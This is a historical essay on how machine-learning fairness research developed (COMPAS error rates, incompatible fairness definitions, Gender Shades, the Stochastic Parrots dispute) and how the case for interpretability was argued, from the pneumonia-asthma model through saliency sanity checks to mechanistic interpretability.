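In December 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a one-day workshop at NIPS in Montreal called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. Its official description cited a White House review of big data that had asked for more technical expertise to stop discrimination. The organisers presented fairness to the conference as a source of "challenging constraints" and of problems that might have "novel computational solutions". They asked how a classifier could stay accurate without discriminating,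 and which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful.

The day covered a broader range of topics, according to *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on mathbabe, the blog of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who spoke on the closing panel. Michael Tschantz described creating fake web users who differed only in gender. Google showed the "men" many more adverts for coaching for jobs paying over $200,000, though he could not tell whether Google or the advertisers were responsible. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that could prove an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everyone. David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about working with civil-rights groups, and the audience discussed which stories might persuade legislators.

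Sorelle Friedler showed that deleting race from a program that sorts job applications may achieve little, because a postcode can reveal an applicant's race. Her team proposed ranking applicants within their own group and giving the program only the percentile. O'Neil approved and noted that this was essentially affirmative action, but O'Neil's post does not mention that the United States had already tried something similar. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that the federal employment service began converting test scores into percentiles within each ethnic group in 1981, and that Congress banned the practice in 1991.

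### Two ways to count COMPAS's errors

Fairness became a much more public question in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it when deciding whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained two years of scores and matched them to arrest records. They treated scores of 1 to 4 out of 10 as low risk and scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

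| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the kind of figure in the last row, which showed that a higher-risk rating meant about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. A judge could therefore read the rating the same way for everyone. Both sides had calculated correctly from the same data.

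Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had made a data-processing error that raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the share of higher-risk defendants who were rearrested but has little effect on the figures in the middle rows, so it hardly affects the argument about errors.

### Equality of opportunity

A few months later Hardt, the workshop's co-organiser, published a definition of fairness in NIPS's main track with Price and Srebro. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) began by rejecting a popular alternative, demographic parity, under which a lender must approve the same share of each group. A lender could meet this requirement by choosing good borrowers from one group and careless ones from another. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity forbids a lender from using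 a perfect predictor to lend to everyone who will repay and nobody else.

Let Y = 1 if a person would repay a loan, Ŷ = 1 if the lender approves it, and A = 0 or 1 for the person's group. Equality of opportunity requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Under the condition Cole proposed in 1973, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires this for people who would default (Y = 0).

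Hardt and colleagues also showed how to meet the condition without retraining the model. The lender takes an existing credit score and chooses a separate cut-off for each group, so that the same share of the people who would repay is approved in each. Many pairs of cut-offs do this, and a quick search finds the most profitable pair. Equalised odds is harder to meet, and usually requires the lender to approve some borderline applicants at random.

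They tried this on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, imagining a lender that profits from a borrower with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. With one cut-off for everyone, the lender made 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. Equality of opportunity removed that gap, and the lender still made 92.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

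The paper's framing suited its audience. The condition becomes easier to meet as predictions become more accurate, and Hardt and colleagues describe it as "fully aligned with the central goal of supervised machine learning". A researcher who cared only about accuracy could work on fairness without changing goals. Unlike the testing researchers of the 1970s, Hardt and colleagues were also writing for people who could build the fix into a program immediately. No public evidence shows how much the framing mattered to reviewers, who were also judging a new algorithm, a proof that it was close to optimal and results on real data.

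Hardt and colleagues showed what their test could miss by constructing two imaginary cases with identical statistics. In one, the score uses something like the language a person speaks at home, which reveals their group but has no direct bearing on repayment. In the other, the score depends only on wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups. The first looks like profiling and the second may not, but no test based only on scores, outcomes and group membership can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommended treating a failed test as a reason to investigate, and did not regard a passed test as proof of fairness.

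### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
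- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend and the tool flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones on average. Multiplying these gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

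Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 2,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 1,000 people reoffend. The tool flags 700 of them, along with 175 of the 1,000 people who do not reoffend (17.5%). In the second group the base rate is 0.2, so 400 people reoffend. The tool flags 280 of them, along with 70 of the 1,600 people who do not reoffend (about 4.4%). A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders, but someone who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

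The base rates in ProPublica's data were 51% and 39%, so a tool that met Northpointe's definition of fairness could not also meet ProPublica's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They showed that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates: the scores are equally reliable for both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Darlington had identified almost the same two exceptions in 1971. The theorem also applies to human judges who estimate risk, so replacing the software with a person would not avoid the trade-off.

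Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS's flags stayed equally reliable for Black and white defendants, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She suggested that it may sometimes be better to let reliability differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

The unequal errors are still harmful, despite the mathematics. Suppose a judge gives every flagged defendant a sentence one year longer than everyone else's. With ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

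Capability venues would naturally welcome this kind of result, because a reviewer can check the identity in a few minutes and test it on public data without deciding whether ProPublica or Northpointe has the better idea of justice. Researchers can also write further papers by relaxing one condition and measuring the effect on the others. The two original results appeared in the journal *Big Data* and at a conference on theoretical computer science, but NIPS published a follow-up, *On Fairness and Calibration*, in 2017, with Kleinberg and Raghavan among its authors.

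Chouldechova's framing moved in the same direction. The first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) took its idea of fairness from educational and psychological testing. A revision four months later compared several definitions, including those used in machine learning, and listed "fair machine learning" as a keyword. The mathematical identity and the COMPAS base rates stayed the same. The revision also corrected the claim that a score with the same meaning in both groups always produces equally reliable flags, so reaching a different audience was not her only purpose.

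Neither proof settles which kind of error a court should equalise. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend an answer, and Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The proofs also take the outcome data as given. COMPAS's makers and critics used arrests as the outcome because nobody can observe every crime, and Chouldechova noted that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the difference in base rates between groups comes from policing.

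### What a formula leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, made a more general objection. Computer scientists simplify a problem by drawing a boundary around part of it and specifying what goes in and what comes out. For fairness, this tends to leave out the people and institutions that determine whether an outcome is just. Selbst and colleagues describe five traps:

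- In the framing trap, researchers study the score but leave out the rest of the system, such as a judge who follows it for some defendants and overrules it for others.
- In the portability trap, they move a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold.
- In the formalism trap, they expect a formula to capture all of what fairness means, though people argue about its meaning and also care about procedure, such as a chance to contest the evidence.
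- In the ripple effect trap, they overlook how the tool will change the behaviour of the people around it.
- In the solutionism trap, they never consider that the best response may involve no technology.

Some of the critics had tried the formal approach. Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, two of the five authors, had developed the percentile method that Friedler presented in 2014.

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues answered this kind of criticism in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). The group included Kleinberg and Raghavan, who had co-written the incompatibility proof, and one of the 2014 workshop's organisers. They agreed that computing cannot solve social problems by itself but argued that it can still help people who want deeper reform. Researchers can diagnose a problem by measuring it, as they did with the differences in COMPAS's errors. An institution that writes a formal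 rule has to state what it is trying to achieve, which gives others something definite to dispute. Formal work can also show that a promised technical fix is impossible, and a scandal about an algorithm can draw attention to an older injustice that people had stopped noticing.

Much of the disagreement is about what people do once a formula has shown a disparity. The formula does the damage Selbst and colleagues feared if an institution equalises one error rate and declares the matter closed, but it does what Abebe and colleagues hoped if it leads people to ask why arrest rates differ. Research on testing in the 1970s supports both views. Robert Linn wrote in 1976 that the models contained hidden values that researchers should discuss openly, and the formulas had made those values easier to see. But the field kept looking for an unambiguous statistic and lost touch with the public dispute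 that had given it a purpose.

### A conference of its own

The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, known as FAT*, took place in New York in February 2018. PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* include a mathematical study of how much requiring fairness reduces accuracy, alongside papers on gender stereotypes in Bollywood films and on the limits of automated social-media analysis. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, the following year. By 2020 it ran interactive sessions as well as research papers, and ACM FAT*'s *Program Schedule* (2020) lists titles such as "Ethics on the Ground: From Principles to Practice". It took its present name, FAccT, for the 2021 edition.

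NIPS hosted the first workshop and accepted Hardt's paper, and ICML and NIPS continued to publish fairness algorithms after FAT* began, so capability venues had not driven the subject out. But a legal scholar or sociologist gains little from an informal workshop paper or a main track devoted to AI research. A separate conference gave these scholars reviewers from their own disciplines and a publication they could list when applying for jobs. The most likely explanation for the separation is that NIPS had room for only one part of the subject and the organisers wanted to keep the parts together.

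FAccT has stayed small. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counts 70 FAccT papers in 2020 and 206 in 2025, when NeurIPS had 5,286. *Mind the Gap!* found that ethics researchers seldom write papers with AI safety researchers.

Laufer and colleagues studied the community in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), coding its papers by topic, method and discipline, analysing its citations, and surveying members and affiliates. They regard FAccT as the central venue for its subject and looked for ways its research could have more effect outside universities. The study is partly a self-examination, and the survey provides little evidence about researchers who never joined. The study also cannot show whether the field would have had more influence if it had stayed inside NeurIPS.

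### Gender Shades and the companies it named

*Gender Shades*, the best-known paper from the first FAT*, had an immediate effect on industry. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of test images contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type. Microsoft's program misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

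*Gender Shades* reported error rates, which every engineer at these companies already used, but separately for groups that an overall average had hidden. It offered no new definition of fairness and no algorithm for achieving it. IBM and Microsoft responded that they were working on the problem, and all three companies released new versions within months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM.

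Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from two companies that the original audit had not named. Amazon's misclassified the gender of 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.5%. This suggests that being named made a difference, though nobody had tested those two companies earlier, so they might have been improving as well. Amazon rejected the result, saying that Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version of its software and that guessing gender is a different task from identifying a person, which was what concerned critics of police use.

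Amazon was right that the tasks are different, but the systems were similar enough that large errors on one were a reason to test the other. Critics of surveillance also had a worry close to the solutionism trap, that a company could fix unequal accuracy and then sell the police a system that recognises everyone equally well. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft suspended or ruled out sales to police for the time being. The protests probably influenced these decisions more than the audits did, which had appeared one and two years before.

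### LeCun, Gebru and biased data

That same month, a dispute on Twitter brought the argument about formulas and social context to a much larger audience. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurred face into a plausible sharp one. When someone gave it a blurred photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that PULSE relied on a model trained mostly on photographs of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru, who by then co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that she was tired of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote, and referred LeCun to a tutorial she had just given with Emily Denton.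 In her view, harm also depends on which systems people choose to build, who builds them and whom they are used on.

LeCun answered that he had been explaining one program's mistake and had never claimed that data was the only source of bias. He listed others, including a model's design, its training objective and the way people deploy it. He also thought bias mattered much more in a product than in a research paper, so the main responsibility lay with engineers who deploy systems. Gebru's supporters objected to that division of responsibility because companies often build products from research models. They also objected to the way a senior scientist had lectured an expert on her own subject. LeCun later asked people to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics, and said he was withdrawing from serious discussion on Twitter.

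LeCun's explanation of PULSE was probably mostly correct. Its developers also thought the training data was the most likely cause, though they allowed for others. LeCun's longer list of causes brought him closer to Gebru than his first post had suggested. They still disagreed about whether a researcher's responsibility ends with accurately explaining why a model fails, and better data would not resolve that disagreement.

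### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

Later in 2020 Gebru and several colleagues at Google, together with the linguist Emily Bender and others, submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to FAccT. They warned that ever-larger language models use a great deal of energy, that text scraped from the internet over-represents dominant views, and that readers may mistake fluent output for understanding. They recommended weighing these problems before building a model and putting more effort into choosing and documenting its training data.

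Google asked the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said they had sent it for internal review only a day before the conference's deadline, although the company needed two weeks to review it. He also said the paper fell short of Google's standard for publication because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

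Gebru and her supporters replied that the company had already approved the submission, and that other Google researchers often gave equally short notice without trouble. They added that internal review normally checked for confidential information, and that judging the literature was the job of the conference's reviewers. Gebru asked who had raised the objections and how the decision was made, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and criticised an email in which she had urged colleagues to stop working on the company's diversity programmes. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Silva also writes that the paper led to her dismissal.

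Google's motives are hard to judge from outside because it did not publish the internal reviews. But missing references are a common fault that authors can usually correct before publication, and Dean's account does not explain well why this paper had to be withdrawn. More than two thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the company had handled the matter but did not concede that it had fired Gebru or suppressed the research.

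FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021. Seven people had worked on it, but only four were named, because an employer had required some of them to remove their names. One was listed as "Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the ethics team with Gebru and written the history of fairness in testing with Hutchinson. Google had dismissed Mitchell in February, saying that she had broken its security rules by moving files out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship that year.

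## How the case for interpretability was disputed and redefined

In the mid-1990s a US health-care project trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A hospital could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and is safer for them. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published a comparison of the methods in 1997. One program learned a set of rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than other patients to die of pneumonia.

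*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained that asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that relied on this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

Ordinary testing would not have caught this. Researchers test a model on patients it has not seen, but the same hospitals had treated those patients in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that puts their risk at 5% matches the past records perfectly. If a hospital then sends 1,000 of these patients home, 200 die instead of 50. ProPublica could find COMPAS's unequal errors by counting them, but the extra deaths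 here can't be counted until a hospital acts on the predictions.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted facts about a patient. AUC is the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for a clinical trial and chose logistic regression instead. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they did not know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

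This became the standard safety argument for *interpretability*, the ability of people to understand what a model has learned or why it gives a particular answer. A model may have learned something dangerous that its test score does not show, so people should be able to inspect what it has learned. The evidence in the pneumonia case is indirect, however. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma error because a less accurate program had, but nobody found the error by looking inside the networks.

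### A model that doctors could read and repair

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the original data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and trained a model designed for people to read:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, a scale on which separate risks can be added. β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts.

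A doctor can follow the sum for a single patient. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. This brings the total to at least about −0.85, or a 30% chance of death, before counting anything else.

The model had 56 terms, and the one for asthma repeated the old error of lowering the predicted risk. A doctor could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients, probably because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the team in the 1990s had not known about the chest-pain problem because the rule-based program had no rule about it. An odd-looking curve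 for heart rate led to the discovery that the recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal.

Readability did not reduce accuracy on this task. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the best of the less readable models trained alongside it and 0.843 for logistic regression. A second model of the same kind, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, also matched the best model on that task. But it had more than 4,000 terms, each with its own graph, and few doctors would read them all to look for another rule like the one about asthma. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

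Researchers at capability venues soon heard about the case. Caruana presented it at NIPS in 2016, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) used it near the start of their ICML tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Caruana gave a NeurIPS workshop talk in 2018 under the blunter title *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*.

### Alchemy at NIPS 2017

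In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a NIPS award for work from ten years earlier and used the speech to criticise the field. Greydanus (2017), who attended while working on a US government project on explainable AI, summarised Rahimi's complaint as being that researchers spent too much time raising scores and too little finding out why their methods succeeded or failed. Rahimi called machine learning the new alchemy. He said that machine-learning systems now affected health care and elections, and that he wanted them to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

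Yann LeCun posted a reply within hours, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He agreed that understanding is good but called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics, because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude had already done damage by leading the field to neglect neural networks for more than ten years. They worked well in practice, but nobody could prove that their training would succeed. LeCun advised Rahimi to work on the missing theory instead of complaining.

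LeCun's point that people invented things like the steam engine before they understood them is a good answer to anyone who wants researchers to stop inventing things they cannot explain. It is a weaker answer to Rahimi's worry about systems already in use, because it can be reasonable to invent something before understanding it and still be wrong to use it in a hospital.

People continued the argument over lunch and in the corridors, and Greydanus thought both sides were glad to have it because the field offered few places for such discussions. A few months later, Rahimi and several colleagues took a more practical proposal to ICLR. Live Science reported in *Google AI Expert* that they wanted researchers to remove parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked, and to run basic sanity tests on its results. Reviewers could ask for either of these, which made the proposal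 easier to act on than the complaint about alchemy.

Rahimi was mainly concerned with why training methods work. A symposium on interpretability at the same conference, which drew more than 3,000 people by Greydanus's count, included a debate about whether people need to understand what a trained model has learned. The announcement, *Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), argued for interpretability on safety grounds, saying that developers of self-driving cars would need to understand the cars' "rare but costly mistakes".

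Caruana and Patrice Simard argued that interpretability is necessary, and Kilian Weinberger and LeCun argued that it is not. Caruana and Simard were among the symposium's five organisers, according to the proceedings edited by Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues (2017). LeCun compared models to medicines, arguing that people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked and that regulators approve drugs on trial results. Caruana replied with the pneumonia case, in which the usual test had a fault that nobody would have noticed without a readable model. LeCun conceded only that one has to test carefully.

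### Could better testing replace understanding?

LeCun's position is stronger than that short exchange suggests. On this view, the pneumonia researchers used the wrong test. They measured how well the model predicted deaths under existing care, but they needed to know what would happen if hospitals followed its advice. A trial could show this if doctors began with a few patients, could overrule the model, and stopped if too many people got worse. It could reveal dangerous advice about asthma, chest pain or pregnancy without anyone having to guess the problem in advance.

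Reading a model, by contrast, reveals only the errors that seem odd to the reader. The 1990s team had readable models but missed the chest-pain problem for about twenty years. A reader may also approve a pattern that looks sensible but is false.

Even advocates of interpretability accept part of this. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) pointed out that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gave aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a system that needs no explanation, because engineers have studied it thoroughly and it has worked well in practice.

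A trial finds dangerous advice partly by letting some patients receive it. Drug companies run laboratory and animal tests first, and inspecting a model can serve the same purpose. Trials are also poor at finding rare failures. If a model is wrong about one patient in a thousand, a trial with 5,000 patients will include about five of them, probably too few for anyone to notice. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that for complex tasks nobody can list all the situations in which a system might fail. Testing alone is therefore most convincing where mistakes do little harm or where long use has already exposed them, and the pneumonia model met neither condition.

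### What would count as interpretable?

Advocates also had to explain what they meant by interpretability. Lipton found that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the word, and that they used it in different senses. Their common reason for wanting interpretability was a mismatch between the score a model is trained to improve and what people care about when they use it. An employer, for instance, wants a hiring program to be ethical and lawful as well as accurate, but cannot easily include ethics in the score.

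Lipton separated two broad meanings of interpretability. A *transparent* model is one whose workings people can understand. That might mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians can prove how the training method behaves. A *post-hoc explanation* gives useful information about an answer without showing how the model produced it. People explain their own decisions this way, since nobody can inspect how their own brain works.

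These distinctions undermine the common belief that simple kinds of model are always readable and neural networks never are, since a person could follow a small neural network more easily than a list of thousands of rules. Individual weights can also mislead. A model might link flu vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

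Doshi-Velez and Kim called a system interpretable if it can be explained in terms that a person understands. They thought people need it when a problem's formal description is incomplete, and contrasted this with fairness and privacy, where formal definitions had allowed research to flourish. They then proposed three ways to evaluate an explanation:

- Experts use it in their real work, and researchers measure whether they do better, for example whether doctors make fewer diagnostic errors.
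- Ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation.
- Researchers use a formal stand-in for readability, such as the number of rules, and involve no people at all.

Experiments with experts give the best evidence and are the most expensive. A formal proxy for interpretability is cheap and lets researchers compare methods on a benchmark, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended it mainly for kinds of models that experiments with people had already shown to be interpretable.

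Measuring interpretability poses a basic difficulty that researchers on adversarial examples did not face. If people want interpretability because existing metrics leave something out, any metric for interpretability is likely to leave something out too. So although a common metric would have helped the subject at conferences, it might also have defeated the subject's purpose.

At the NIPS symposium, Lipton (2017) complained in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that conferences would publish an algorithm its authors called interpretable but not work on what that claim meant. He blamed incentives, since researchers' careers depended on technical results and technical conferences seldom accepted position papers. He noted that machine-learning researchers often cited doctors who demanded explanations, though few had asked any doctors what they wanted. He also criticised sceptics who said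 that humans cannot explain their decisions either, because those sceptics still ask other people for reasons every day.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

The most popular explanations for image classifiers were *saliency maps*, pictures highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. The simplest kind displays the gradient, which attackers also follow to make adversarial examples. Researchers had invented many variations and often judged them by whether the highlighted area looked right.

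*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depended on the network at all. Of the six authors, Goodfellow and Gilmer had worked on adversarial examples and Hardt on fairness, both described earlier.

In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its learning should change. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, because the shuffled labels had no connection with the pictures. Its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

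Maps made from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Two other methods gave mixed results. A person could still make out the bird in their maps after much of the network was randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so part of what a viewer sees is the original picture.

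Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained network. Its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. This is a serious problem for anyone using such a map to find faults in a model, because the map would look equally reassuring if the model had learned nothing.

NeurIPS published the paper in its main track. It offered two tests that were easy to run and gave fairly clear results, whereas Lipton had presented a conceptual criticism at workshops. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) then showed that the tests' results depended on the images. When pictures contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and the correct label depended on only one of them, Guided BackProp now passed and highlighted the object that mattered. The 2021 paper also observed that for most pictures nobody knows what the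 correct map would look like. The 2018 results still show that a convincing map can be uninformative, but they are weaker evidence that Guided BackProp's maps always are.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that better explanation methods were the wrong goal. If an explanation matched a complicated model perfectly, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If an explanation disagrees with the model in 10% of cases, a defendant or a patient cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. Even a correct saliency map shows only which parts of an image a network uses. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.

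Rudin wanted courts and hospitals to use models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Many researchers assumed that this would make the models less accurate, and a US defence agency had illustrated the supposed trade-off with a graph that contained no data. Rudin called the trade-off a myth for data made up of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained much more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

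COMPAS was Rudin's main example. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest equally well. Complexity also makes human error more likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. Rudin also faulted ProPublica's investigation for relying on an explanation model. ProPublica had fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS might instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. This objection does not apply to the unequal error rates that ProPublica found by counting.

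Rudin's argument is hard to rebut for bail decisions, and Rudin suggested that companies resist it partly because they can't charge much for a model with only three rules. The argument is less useful for photographs and text, where individual pixels or words mean little on their own. Rudin thought some forms of interpretability could be built into image classifiers without losing accuracy, but nobody has replaced a large language model with a short list of rules, so people who worried about the most capable systems had to find a way to understand networks that already existed.

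### Two communities studying the same models

In March 2020, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, and colleagues began publishing a series of online articles in which they tried to work out what individual neurons in image classifiers computed and how the connections between them formed small "circuits". Olah called this *mechanistic interpretability* to distinguish it from saliency maps, which were losing credibility. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) tells the history of the term and of the people who adopted it.

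Some of the group moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, comparing the work to recovering a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs. Their best-known result concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on. Given the sequence ABABA, a model may predict B because some heads locate an earlier A and others pick out whatever followed it. Researchers can test this by changing the heads and checking whether the prediction changes, which gives stronger evidence than a map that merely looks right.

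This approach was new for image classifiers but much less so for language. Specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had been analysing the insides of their models since at least 2016. They had located information in particular layers and neurons, and some had confirmed their findings by altering the model. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. By 2020 the ACL's main conference had a track for the subject.

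The newcomers mostly did not know these people. Many came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, in online forums and chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because it might help others build more powerful systems. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed.

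When mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. One dispute concerned activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see what that part does. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, classed the technique as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with introducing it. Two other papers had used the technique two years before that paper. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social network.

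Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the term "mechanistic interpretability" has four meanings. In the strict sense, it refers to research that finds the causal steps inside a model, and in a looser sense to any study of a model's insides. It can also mean whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, or all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older NLP community and naturally notice when its work is neglected, but the earlier papers they cite are easy to check.

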